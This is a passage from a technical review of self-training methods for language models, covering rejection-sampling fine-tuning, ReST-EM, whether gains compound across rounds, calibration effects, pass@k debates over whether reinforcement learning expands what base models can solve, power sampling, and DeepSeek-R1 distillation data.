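They applied rejection-sampling fine-tuning to five LLaMA models from Meta, with 100 attempts at each training question. The first two columns below give accuracy on test questions, and the others give the number of solutions to training questions.

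| Model | Human solutions only | With own solutions added | Correct solutions per question | Distinct solutions per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 35.9% | 41.7% | 53.3 | 5.25 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 41.6% | 47.5% | 60.8 | 5.19 |
| LLaMA 13B | 43.0% | 49.1% | 62.5 | 5.26 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 50.0% | 54.8% | 71.6 | 5.29 |
| LLaMA 33B | 54.6% | 54.5% | 88.7 | 2.78 |

The largest model produced the most correct solutions but did not improve when trained on them. It had overfitted the training questions and kept writing the same few solutions. Even at a temperature of 1.0, it produced only 4.77 distinct solutions per question, fewer than the smaller models. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the number of distinct solutions matters more than the number of correct ones. In support of this, keeping all the duplicates gave about the same accuracy as removing them but took much more compute.

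Their definition of "distinct" is generous, since 3 + 4 and 4 + 3 count as different equations. They argue that a model that sees only one solution can hardly learn that the order doesn't matter.

More sampling brought diminishing returns. For the smallest model, the number of distinct solutions per question rose from 1.44 with three attempts to 2.93 with 25 and 5.25 with 100, but three attempts already added about two points of accuracy. Extra attempts can only produce new solutions to existing questions, and Yuan and colleagues expected them to help less than new questions would.

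Pooling solutions from several models worked better. Four models together supplied an average of 12.84 distinct solutions per question, and training on pooled solutions raised LLaMA 7B's accuracy to 49.3%. Larger models wrote some of the demonstrations, so this is not pure self-training, and distillation could account for part of the extra gain.

### Repeating the process without human solutions

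Singh and colleagues at Google DeepMind built ReST-EM, in which the model makes many attempts at each problem, as in rejection-sampling fine-tuning. As in STaR, the process repeats, and each round of training starts from the base model. They dropped rationalization after early trials in which it greatly increased the number of solutions with the right answer but wrong reasoning. They also left human solutions out of the training data, apart from the examples in the prompt.

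The experiments trained PaLM 2 models on 7,500 competition problems from MATH and 2,342 introductory programming tasks from APPS, with a pass-or-fail check for each set. On both sets, models that trained on their own filtered solutions improved considerably more than models that trained on human ones. The human solutions therefore weren't the best available demonstrations for these problems, but this doesn't imply that PaLM 2 was better at mathematics than the people who wrote them. A model can produce many solutions to a problem where the dataset has only one, and that alone might explain much of the difference.

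Singh and colleagues also compared restarting from the base model with an earlier method that continues from the latest model. Accuracy on the training task was similar, but restarting gave much better results on tasks outside the training data. ReST-EM models also improved on related tests, including a Hungarian high-school mathematics final.

Several rounds did better than one, but the improvements became small after a couple of rounds. The researchers suspected that the model was overfitting a small set of training problems.

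### Whether gains compound

A self-training loop compounds if each round makes the next more productive. A model could then keep improving without new help, which would matter far more than a single improvement of a few points. Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, looked for this effect in conditions that seemed to favour it.

Each task gives the model two examples of a transformation of text such as names or dates, and the model has to write a short program that performs it. Strozzi created the tasks by running randomly generated programs, so new ones took almost no effort to make. An interpreter checked each answer exactly, including on examples the model hadn't seen. Lucky successes were therefore much rarer than on CommonsenseQA. The experiment used no larger model, so any gain had to come from the loop.

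Strozzi trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, in two rounds. In each round, the model attempted new tasks and then trained on its successful programs. Strozzi ran the whole process with four training seeds and measured pass@8 on 200 easy tasks and 200 hard ones.

| Tasks | Average gain in round one | Average gain in round two |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | +7.2 points | +1.9 points |
| Hard | +5.1 points | +2.8 points |

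The gains did not speed up in any run, and one run got slightly worse on the easy tasks in the second round. Replication was important because the first run, averaged over six evaluation seeds, had shown gains of 3.2 and then 3.9 points on the hard tasks, which could have been mistaken for the start of compounding.

Strozzi attributes the slowdown to a shrinking supply of problems that the starting model could solve occasionally, but the results only partly support this. The starting model solved 46% of the easy tasks with eight attempts per task and 68% with 64. The first round closed about a third of that gap and the second closed about an eighth of what remained, so progress slowed faster than the gap shrank. The number of different correct programs per solved task rose from 2.79 to 4.05, so a loss of variety in the training data doesn't explain the slowdown. Two rounds and four runs are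 enough to cast doubt on whether gains compound in this setting, but too few to show what would happen over more rounds.

In *Better, Faster*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026) ran the older methods STaR and ReST-EM for longer, training Qwen2.5-1.5B for five rounds on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Under both methods, accuracy rose at first and then fell. Their main experiments trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters for three rounds on MedQA and GSM8K. The table gives accuracy averaged over all three models and both tasks, with the researchers' own method, HSIR, in the last row.

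| Method | Start | Round one | Round two | Round three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 62.45% | 64.31% | 65.06% | 64.82% |
| ReST-EM | 62.45% | 67.15% | 69.02% | 69.73% |
| HSIR | 62.45% | 69.16% | 70.68% | 71.33% |

The averages combine tasks with different results. STaR improved every model on GSM8K, but on MedQA the 7-billion-parameter model began at 62.45% and stayed below that in all three rounds. The MedQA test has 1,273 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and most changes between rounds could be noise. The improvement from ReST-EM is too large and too consistent across models to be noise.

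These models weren't purely self-taught, because each began with 1,000 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. Zhong and colleagues also trained models on DeepSeek-R1's traces for all the questions. On GSM8K, three rounds of ReST-EM beat training on the teacher's traces at every model size, though ReST-EM had many more traces per question. On MedQA, training on the teacher's traces did better, by 74.0% to 65.3% for the 7-billion-parameter model. Sampling probably can't supply medical facts that the model never learned, though it can turn up better ways to do arithmetic.

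The researchers blame the plateau on too many easy examples. A question that the model nearly always gets right yields up to ten demonstrations per round, while a hard one yields one or none. Even the 7-billion-parameter model failed all ten attempts on more than 500 of roughly 8,300 questions. Later rounds therefore mostly train the model on things it can already do.

### Costs that accuracy doesn't show

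A model that trains only on its successes gets no practice at recognising its mistakes. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) argue in *EPICAR* that this makes it overconfident. After each answer, they asked the model whether the answer was correct and took the probability of "yes" relative to "no" as its confidence. They grouped answers by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups to get the calibration error. A model that is 90% confident in every answer and right 60% of the time has a calibration error of 0.30.

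They ran three rounds of STaR on MATH with six models.

| Model | Accuracy before and after | Calibration error before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 3.3% → 3.5% | 0.841 → 0.838 |
| Llama-3-3B | 7.6% → 7.4% | 0.376 → 0.382 |
| Llama-3-8B | 13.3% → 13.5% | 0.496 → 0.494 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 41.4% → 38.2% | 0.101 → 0.124 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 40.7% → 43.2% | 0.093 → 0.273 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 45.9% → 49.5% | 0.196 → 0.179 |

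Only Qwen-3-4B became much worse calibrated, although Yeom and colleagues describe the harm as consistent. The Llama models barely changed in accuracy or calibration, and Qwen-3-8B became more accurate and slightly better calibrated. On the easier problems in GSM8K, the same training reduced Qwen-3-4B's calibration error from 0.364 to 0.099. The model also became better at giving right answers more confidence than wrong ones, even on MATH. These results show that self-training can badly distort a model's confidence, but not that it usually does.

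The proposed remedy trains the model on its correct solutions and also on judging whether a given attempt, right or wrong, is correct. This reduced Qwen-3-4B's calibration error on MATH to 0.137, with accuracy about the same as under STaR. But Qwen-3-1.7B's error rose to 0.297, much worse than under STaR. Better calibration can reduce the number of samples needed. When the 8-billion-parameter models' answers were combined by a vote weighted by confidence, ten samples did as well as 30 from a STaR model.

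Repeated training can also damage other skills. Zhong and colleagues tested a method that trains on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions and continues from the latest model each time. Over three rounds of training on GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B stayed near 92% on that task, but its accuracy on MedQA fell from 52.6% after the first round to 41.3% after the third. Their own version, with better-selected solutions, kept MedQA accuracy at about 53%, so continuing from the latest model doesn't have to cause this damage.

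### More demonstrations for hard problems

If easy examples cause the plateau, more demonstrations for hard problems should help. HSIR, the method of Zhong and colleagues, gets them from failed attempts. A model sometimes reaches the right answer partway through a trace and then abandons it. HSIR searches failed traces for such points, cuts the trace there and has the model answer immediately. Of the questions that the model had failed in all ten attempts, about 70% had at least one usable attempt. A second filter removes repetitive traces.

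Recycling failures raised the smallest model's MedQA accuracy after one round from 41.6% to 44.5%. Guiding the model with the correct answer, which is close to rationalization, did not improve on ordinary ReST-EM. The full method beat ReST-EM on average in every round.

The recycled traces may not contain good reasoning. In an example from the paper, the model has not settled on option C or D when it writes "perhaps the answer is D". The method cuts the trace there because D is correct. With only four options, a model that has not settled on an answer will often mention the right one by chance. The recycled traces are also shorter than the others, which may explain some of the gain.

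HSIR does not remove the plateau either. Its average gains over three rounds were 6.7, 1.5 and 0.7 points. In the five-round test, it kept improving while STaR and ReST-EM declined, but its gains shrank each round. Zhong and colleagues infer that self-training has an upper bound. A problem remains out of reach if the right answer does not appear in any attempt.

### Training the verifier too

An answer key can be used to reject a wrong solution but not to locate the error. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, trained a verifier to locate it. A model that can't find the flaw in a solution unaided often can when it has a correct solution for comparison. They therefore had the verifier comment on attempts with the reference solution in its prompt, and trained a copy of the same model to give similar comments without seeing the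 reference. Plain imitation of the comments didn't help, but on-policy distillation from the version with the reference did.

They then used this verifier to train the problem-solving model, Qwen3-8B, which had already plateaued under reinforcement learning on difficult mathematics. In the new stage, the model wrote a solution, received comments from the verifier and revised its work, with a reward if the final answer was correct. This training raised its first-attempt accuracy without the verifier from 36.7% to 47.7% on hard problems, and from 10.7% to 14.7% on problems that the original Qwen3-8B had failed in all 32 attempts. The same number of extra steps of ordinary reinforcement learning did not improve its accuracy.

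Most of this gain came from practice at revising rather than from the trained verifier. Over both sets of problems together, first-attempt accuracy rose from 23.7% to 31.2% with the trained verifier, and to 29.8% when the model commented on its own work instead. The verifier's better comments made more difference when the model could also revise at test time. After 20 rounds of revision, accuracy reached 43.3% with the trained verifier and 39.4% with the model's own comments.

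On whether gains compound, the experiment shows that a model that plateaus under one training method can still improve under another. But Wu and Raghunathan ran only one round of the new stage, so the experiment doesn't show whether a second round would have added as much. The new stage also used reinforcement learning rather than imitation of filtered solutions.

Strozzi also trained a verifier, though only to choose among finished programs. When candidates fitted the visible examples but disagreed on new examples, the verifier picked a correct program about 93% of the time, compared with 53% for the simple rule it replaced. It couldn't help when all the candidates were wrong. It was also needed less as self-training went on, because the candidates disagreed less often.

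### The effect of model size

Early experiments found opposite effects of model size. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning stopped working for the largest LLaMA model, while ReST-EM helped larger PaLM 2 models more than smaller ones. The difficulty of the problems may explain the difference. LLaMA 33B already solved its GSM8K training questions 89% of the time, so it had little left to learn from its own solutions, whereas ReST-EM used MATH and APPS, which are harder. Yuan and colleagues could still improve the 33-billion-parameter model with solutions from smaller models, which were more varied than its own.

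The plateau of a small model on a fixed set of problems may be poor evidence of how a larger model would do on harder ones. Failures of small models can also mislead. GPT-2 couldn't start the loop that worked for GPT-J, and Llama-3-1B, which solved about 3% of MATH problems, had few correct solutions to train on. An experimenter with only those two models might have concluded that self-training doesn't work.

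The models in the 2026 experiments had at most 8 billion parameters, and none went beyond five rounds of self-training. Many were instruct models, already fine-tuned to follow instructions, and that earlier training may have used up some of the easy gains. Most of the experiments reused the same few thousand problems each round, whereas a large developer can collect new and harder ones. Strozzi's model got new tasks every round and its improvement still slowed, but the tasks were no harder than the earlier ones, and the programs were only a few operations long.

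## Tests of whether training solves problems the base model never could

Gains from self-training loops level off, perhaps because the loops run out of problems that the base model can sometimes solve. If so, the base model could solve every problem the trained model solves, given enough attempts. Since 2025 many researchers have tested this by giving both models hundreds of attempts at the same problems.

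### Looking for curves that cross

The usual test draws between 128 and 1,024 responses per problem from each model and plots pass@k, the share of problems solved within k attempts, against k. The trained model nearly always leads at k = 1. If training taught it to solve new problems, it should still lead at large k. If training only made occasional successes more frequent, the base model should catch up. If training also eliminated some rare successes, the base model should overtake it.

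Suppose a base model is tested on 100 problems and solves 60 of them on 20% of attempts and the other 40 on 1% of attempts. Training raises the success rate to 90% on the 60 easier problems and to 5% on 20 of the harder ones, but lowers it to zero on the remaining 20. Pass@1 rises from 12% to 55%, while pass@256 falls from 97% to 80%.

A crossing shows that the trained model solves fewer problems overall, but it may still solve some that the base model cannot. For example, a model that gained five problems and lost seven would solve two fewer in total. Ruling out such gains requires comparing the two models problem by problem.

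Most of these tests study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards rather than imitation of filtered samples. Both methods share the main constraint that they have no success to learn from when every attempt at a problem fails. Imitation probably also loses rare solutions, since Zhu and colleagues found that a model trained only on successes fell behind the base model when each had more than eight attempts per problem. But a developer who filters samples can keep one solution of each kind and restart from the base model every round, which may preserve more variety. Strozzi's self-training experiment fits the general pattern, as the trained model with eight attempts still solved fewer easy tasks than the starting model with 64.

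### The original result

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran the tests that most later work responds to. For mathematics and programming, they compared models released by other groups with the models those groups had started from. For problems with images, they trained a model themselves. Both models in a pair got the same prompt, without worked examples, and in most tests could write up to 16,384 tokens.

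| Area | Starting models | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 (7B, 14B and 32B), Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B | GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva, Olympiad, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 |
| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Problems with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista, MathVision |

In all three areas, the trained models led at small k, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at k = 128. Two models known for high AIME scores began nearly 30 points ahead of their base models on that contest but lost their lead as k increased.

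The problem-by-problem comparison gave a similar result. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. On about 50 consecutive programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one the starting model had missed.

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of getting the right one at least once in 1,024 tries. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those that a model solved on fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model produced at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model did so for 23 of 25. On AIME, the base model did so for five of six, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six. The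 samples are small, but they show no sign that the base model relied more on luck than the trained model did. Guessing is also very unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass every unit test.

To find out whether the trained model's reasoning was new to the base model, Yue and colleagues used perplexity,

PPL = exp(−(1/T) · Σ log π(y_t | x, y_<t))

which is low when a model finds a response of T tokens predictable. For two AIME problems, they collected 16 responses from each model and had the base model score them. The trained model's responses fell in the lower part of the range that the base model gave to its own responses. In other words, the trained model wrote what the base model already considered likely.

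The perplexity analysis covers only two problems, and averaging over tokens can hide a decisive step. If one token in a 1,000-token solution has a probability of one in 100,000, it raises the perplexity by only about 1%, yet the base model would almost never write that solution. The analysis therefore shows that the trained model's style was likely under the base model, but not that every idea was.

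Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others from the same collection.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
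| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell by two points. On new problems, pass@1 rose by only three points over the same steps and pass@256 fell by more than four, which means much of the late gain didn't transfer. Drawing 32 responses per training problem instead of eight reduced the loss in pass@k at large k. Raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's recovered only part of that loss.

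A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored clearly higher than its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every k, while a model trained from the same base with reinforcement learning did not. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can bring in reasoning from outside and that current reinforcement learning stays within the base model's limits. The conclusion about distillation rests on one student model, and whether that student gained knowledge or a style of reasoning is a separate question. Most replies have focused on the conclusion about reinforcement learning.

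### How reliable the crossings are

A trained model's pass@k curve may dip below the base model's by chance. Estimates of pass@k at neighbouring values of k reuse the same samples, so a dip that lasts from k = 50 to k = 128 is hardly stronger evidence than a dip at a single k. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, Chen Yang (2026) accepted a crossing only if the trained model was significantly ahead at one k and significantly behind at a larger one, judged by error bands that hold for the whole curve at once.

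Chen Yang retested nine public models on 1,000 mathematics problems with the token limits that researchers usually set. Only one met the standard, and only narrowly, and it failed after a correction for the number of tests. The curves of all four models from the study by Yue and colleagues crossed visibly, but three of the crossings could have been noise. Those crossings may still be real, because the test often had little power. For one of the other models, it would have confirmed a crossing of the estimated size only 14% of the time.

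Token limits can also create or hide a crossing, because an unfinished response counts as wrong and base models tend to write longer responses. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, DeepScaleR, a small mathematics model, ran out of tokens on 12% of attempts and its starting model on 31%, and their curves didn't cross. At 16,000 tokens the curves crossed visibly but not significantly, and at 32,000 the crossing was significant.

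Chen Yang then tested four models at the 32,000-token limit on 1,060 competition problems, after removing any that overlapped with DeepScaleR's training set.

| Trained model | Lead over starting model at k = 1 | Lead at k = 128 | Significant crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 points | −2.0 points | Yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 points | −2.1 points | Yes |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 points | +0.8 points | No |
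| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 points | −0.1 points | No |

Crossings occur in some cases of reinforcement learning but not all, and the losses at k = 128 are small compared with the gains at k = 1.

On average, training improved results on hard problems. But the solve rate fell to zero on 2 to 3% of the problems that the starting models could solve, and these problems account for the whole deficit at large k. For example, the starting model of ProRL-1.5B solved two AIME problems equally often, in 14 of 128 attempts each. After training, the model solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. On problems like the second, the trained models finished their reasoning normally but kept giving the same wrong answer, often the starting model's most common one. Most of these problems remained unsolved even when the models were given up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution. The ferry problem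 would be at risk for the same reason, since most of its failed attempts give 175.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) explains mathematically why so few problems matter. A problem that a model solves with probability p remains unsolved after k attempts with probability (1 − p)^k, so at large k only problems with a tiny p still affect the score. If p falls from 1% to 0.01%, the chance of a success in 256 attempts drops from 92% to 2.5%. Coverage can't fall on problems that the base model never solves, and *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) likewise traces the loss of coverage to problems that the base model rarely solves.

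### Lucky guesses and sound reasoning

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that pass@k is a flawed measure because a base model with hundreds of attempts often reaches the right number through wrong or incomplete reasoning. They propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts a problem as solved only if at least one response has both a correct answer and a correct chain of reasoning. An 8-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning, and the researchers spot-checked its verdicts by hand. Qwen2.5-32B caught up with its trained version, DAPO-Qwen-32B, on pass@k, but the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K at every k up to 1,024.

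This reply addresses the original claim directly and shows that scoring only final answers can overstate a base model's ability. However, the judge's errors may favor the trained model. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects one sound trace in five. A base model with only one sound trace for a problem would lose credit for it 20% of the time, while a trained model with a hundred would almost never lose credit. The reply also can't explain the programming results, where there is little room for guessing.

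Wen and colleagues add a theorem about why training on answers alone should improve reasoning. If sound reasoning leads to a correct answer with probability a, and unsound reasoning does so with a lower probability b, then GRPO gives sound traces a positive advantage on average and unsound traces a negative one. For example, if 10% of traces are sound, a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, the average advantages are about +1.9 and −0.2. The theorem assumes that the group of samples contains both successes and failures, so it explains how sound reasoning becomes more frequent on problems that a model can already solve. This is compatible with Yue and colleagues' claim.

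### Longer training

Another reply is that earlier experiments stopped too soon. *ProRL* (2025), by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, argues that prolonged reinforcement learning expands reasoning boundaries. According to Wen and colleagues' summary, it contends that other researchers trained within a single domain, such as mathematics, and for too few steps for real exploration to begin. This also directly challenges the original claim, because the method is the same and only the amount and range of training differ.

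Other groups have since tested ProRL's models. In Chen Yang's comparison, ProRL-1.5B had the largest gain at k = 1 but still fell behind its starting model at large k. This result reflects the net number of problems solved, so ProRL-1.5B may still have learned to solve some that its starting model could not.

Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Beyond*, built a benchmark to test whether training lets a model solve problems its base model could not. They began with 53,682 mathematics problems and kept those with whole-number answers that a machine could check reliably. They then discarded every problem that a distilled 7-billion-parameter model solved in 16 attempts, took a random sample of the rest and used two stronger models to confirm the answers. They gave 21 open models 1,024 attempts at each remaining problem. On 181 problems, at least one model failed every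 attempt, and on 41, all 11 base models did. The problems aren't especially hard for people, with a median difficulty of about 4 out of 10.

The test uses only the problems that the base model failed in all 1,024 attempts. The table shows how many of these a trained version solved with the same number of attempts.

| Trained model | Method | Problems the base model failed | Share solved after training |
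|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 5.2% |
| ProRL, version 1 | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 7.8% |
| ProRL, version 2 | Reinforcement learning, trained for longer | 115 | 9.6% |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | Reinforcement learning | 99 | 21.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Distillation from a stronger model | 112 | 58.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Distillation from a stronger model | 116 | 66.4% |

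With the extra training in its second version, ProRL solved two more problems. Skywork-OR1-7B did much better, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that its higher sampling temperature and controls on loss of variety helped it explore more. The distilled models solved most of their problems, but their base models and training differed, so the size of the difference is only a rough guide.

Even the smaller gains may be partly luck. A problem that the base model solves once in 2,000 attempts has a 60% chance of remaining unsolved after 1,024 attempts. Given another 1,024 attempts, the base model would have a 40% chance of solving it without any training. A fair comparison therefore has to give the base model a second set of attempts too.

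In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Shan Yang (2026) compared 20 released models with their starting models on physics and mathematics problems, with eight attempts per problem. Yang calculated net reach as the credit for problems that only the trained model solved, minus the credit for problems that only the starting model solved. Net reach was at most 2.1 percentage points on each of the four problem sets. Yang also examined 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, and just five of these results held up after more sampling and a reading of the solutions. Across the 20 models, the number of training steps hardly predicted how much reach they gained.

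A model may fail eight attempts at a problem it could solve with more, so this method should overstate new abilities if anything. But it excludes problems on which the starting model ran out of tokens. Counting those as failures raises ProRL's net reach on physics to 6.7 points. ProRL's second version trained with a limit of 8,000 tokens, and at that limit its entire physics gain came from finishing answers before running out of tokens. Prolonged training may well let a model solve a few new problems, but the evidence so far doesn't support a large expansion in what it can solve.

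### Curricula and new combinations of skills

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, start from the fact that GRPO learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails. Their method runs for three rounds, and each round has three steps:

1. The model makes 256 attempts at every training problem, and the researchers sort the problems by how many attempts the first success took.
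2. A stronger teacher writes reasoning traces for 20 problems near the limit. Ten of these are problems that the model solves only after more than 32 attempts, and ten are problems that it doesn't solve at all. The model fine-tunes on the traces.
3. Ordinary GRPO follows, on a range of difficulty that leaves enough solvable problems to learn from.

The researchers tested five models on two years of AIME problems and on MATH500. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. This is a large gain at the values of k where Yue and colleagues found losses. But the training used a teacher's traces, and Yue and colleagues already accepted that a stronger model's reasoning can extend a student's coverage. Cai and colleagues add that a few dozen traces may be enough if they address the right problems and reinforcement learning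 follows.

Synthetic tasks offer a cleaner test because the experimenter knows which skills each one combines. Practice on short tasks can make a model reliable enough at each step to complete long tasks that its base model would almost never complete, even in 256 attempts.

The addition experiment by Zelikman and colleagues had this structure, although GPT-J learned to extend a procedure shown in human examples rather than invent one. Wen and colleagues cite a study that found the familiar crossing on mathematics benchmarks but different patterns on highly complex puzzles.

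This evidence shows that a model can learn, by training on its own successes, to solve problems that its base model couldn't solve in any practical number of attempts. It doesn't refute the finding about mathematics benchmarks. Most of those problems are short enough for the base model to solve occasionally, and a hard one may need an idea that no easier problem teaches.

### What happens to the variety of solutions

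Pass@k counts solved problems but not the different ways of solving them. In *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2026) drew 256 responses per problem from several models and grouped those with similar wording. The table gives the average number of groups per problem for models with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Training | Correct groups, AIME 2024 | Wrong groups, AIME 2024 | Correct groups, AIME 2025 | Wrong groups, AIME 2025 |
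|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 4.4 | 88.2 | 4.4 | 97.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.3 | 46.1 | 2.3 | 41.1 |
| Teacher's traces | 22.2 | 82.2 | 14.4 | 67.2 |
| Teacher's traces, then reinforcement learning | 22.5 | 22.6 | 7.0 | 16.5 |

Reinforcement learning mainly removed wrong responses, and in most cases it also reduced the number of distinct correct ones. Training on teacher traces greatly increased the variety of correct responses but left many wrong ones. These results support the common practice of distilling first and then applying reinforcement learning. The last row shows ProRL's model, whose long training kept the variety of correct solutions on one contest and halved it on the other.

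The "SFT" in the title is supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's traces, so the finding doesn't imply that training a model on its own filtered solutions would produce any expansion. The grouping also compares solutions as strings of characters, so two differently worded versions of one argument may count as two solutions. This probably exaggerates the variety in long, rambling traces.

### Sharpening without training

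If reinforcement learning mostly concentrates probability on responses that the base model already favours, a better way of sampling from the base model should produce similar results. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this with no training, answer key or verifier. They aim to sample from the power distribution, in which the probability of each complete response is proportional to its base-model probability raised to the power α, or π(y | x)^α. With α = 4, a response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

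Lowering the temperature isn't equivalent to sampling from the power distribution, because it sharpens each token's distribution separately. The model in the earlier example begins with word A 60% of the time and word B 40% of the time, although its most likely complete response begins with B. At a temperature of 1/4, it begins with A on 84% of attempts, whereas under the power distribution with α = 4, it begins with B on more than 99%.

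Computing the power distribution exactly is infeasible for long responses, so Karan and Du approximate it. Their algorithm writes part of a response, picks a random point and rewrites everything after it. It then keeps or rejects the new version based on the probabilities the base model assigns to the old and new versions. After several revisions, it extends the response and repeats the process. The results below are for a single final answer from Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

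| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO, trained on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

On MATH500, power sampling achieved 87% of GRPO's gain, and lowering the temperature alone achieved about two thirds of it. Much of the apparent benefit of training was therefore already available in the base model, and comparisons with ordinary sampling overstate what training adds. Power sampling's pass@k curve stayed above the base model's until the two met at large k, whereas GRPO's levelled off sooner. Single-attempt accuracy can evidently rise a lot without the loss of rare solutions.

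The experiment shows that sharpening could produce most of GRPO's gain, but not that GRPO works by sharpening. Power sampling generated about nine times as many tokens per answer, and it helps only where the base model's most probable reasoning tends to be correct.

### What pass@k leaves out

No finite number of failed attempts can show that a model could never solve a problem. Yue and colleagues point out that even random tokens would eventually spell out a correct solution, so comparing the base and trained models is meaningless with unlimited attempts. Any statement about what a base model can do therefore depends on the number of attempts allowed (k), the temperature, the prompt and the token limit.

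The token limit also matters at k = 1. Shan Yang found that with limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change in pass@1. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models closed most or all of the gap on problems where the trained models had gained by finishing. Where the starting models already had enough tokens, nearly all of the gain was greater reliability. Yang also used a language model to look for the step that made a trained model's solution right and the starting model's wrong. In a sample of problems that the starting models sometimes solved, it identified 26 such steps. All 26 also appeared elsewhere in the starting models' attempts, but the trained models carried them out more reliably.

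Pass@k understates that kind of improvement when k is large. A base model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 64% chance of at least one success in 1,024. A trained model that solves it nine times in ten scores almost 100%, so the difference looks modest, but for a user who asks once, the success rate rises from 0.1% to 90%. With a verifier, the user of the base model could keep sampling, but would need 1,000 attempts on average, compared with about one for the trained model. Without a verifier, the user would have to pick out one correct response from among 999 wrong ones, and a majority vote would discard it.

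## Experiments with traces from a stronger teacher

Distillation can supply demonstrations for problems that a model never solves on its own, but a stronger model must already exist. Many experiments since early 2025 have used as the teacher DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters that DeepSeek-AI released to the public.

### How DeepSeek-AI made its demonstrations

DeepSeek-AI first made its demonstrations to train R1, then reused them for smaller models. *DeepSeek-R1* describes how the company fine-tuned its base model on a few thousand examples written in a conversational style, then trained it with a stage of reinforcement learning. The company sampled several responses from the resulting model for each of a large set of problems and kept only the correct ones. It checked most answers with fixed rules. Where rules wouldn't work, it used another model, DeepSeek-V3, to compare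 the response with a reference answer. It also discarded traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code, because they were hard to read.

This produced about 600,000 reasoning demonstrations. The company added about 200,000 demonstrations of other tasks, such as writing, translation and answering factual questions. Many of these came from the data it had used for DeepSeek-V3.

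| Domain | Demonstrations | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 |
| Programming | 211,129 | 7,436 |
| Science and engineering | 10,124 | 4,929 |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 |
| All | 804,745 | 5,355 |

The set comes to about 4.3 billion tokens. Creating it took only 5,000 of the 147,000 GPU hours that DeepSeek-AI counts for the whole project, or about $10,000 at its assumed rental price. Nearly all the rest went to reinforcement learning.

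The traces came from the checkpoint after the first stage of reinforcement learning, not from the finished R1. That checkpoint, apparently the one DeepSeek calls Dev2, scored 74.0% on the 2024 AIME, while R1 scored 79.8%. Comparing the students with R1 therefore overstates how far they fell short of their actual teacher.

### Six students

DeepSeek-AI fine-tuned four Qwen2.5 models and two Llama models on the full set for two or three passes. It used no reinforcement learning on the students, although it expected this to improve them considerably. The table gives single-attempt accuracy, except for Codeforces, a programming contest site, where the figure is a rating. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 PhD-level science questions.

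| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench (programming) | Codeforces |
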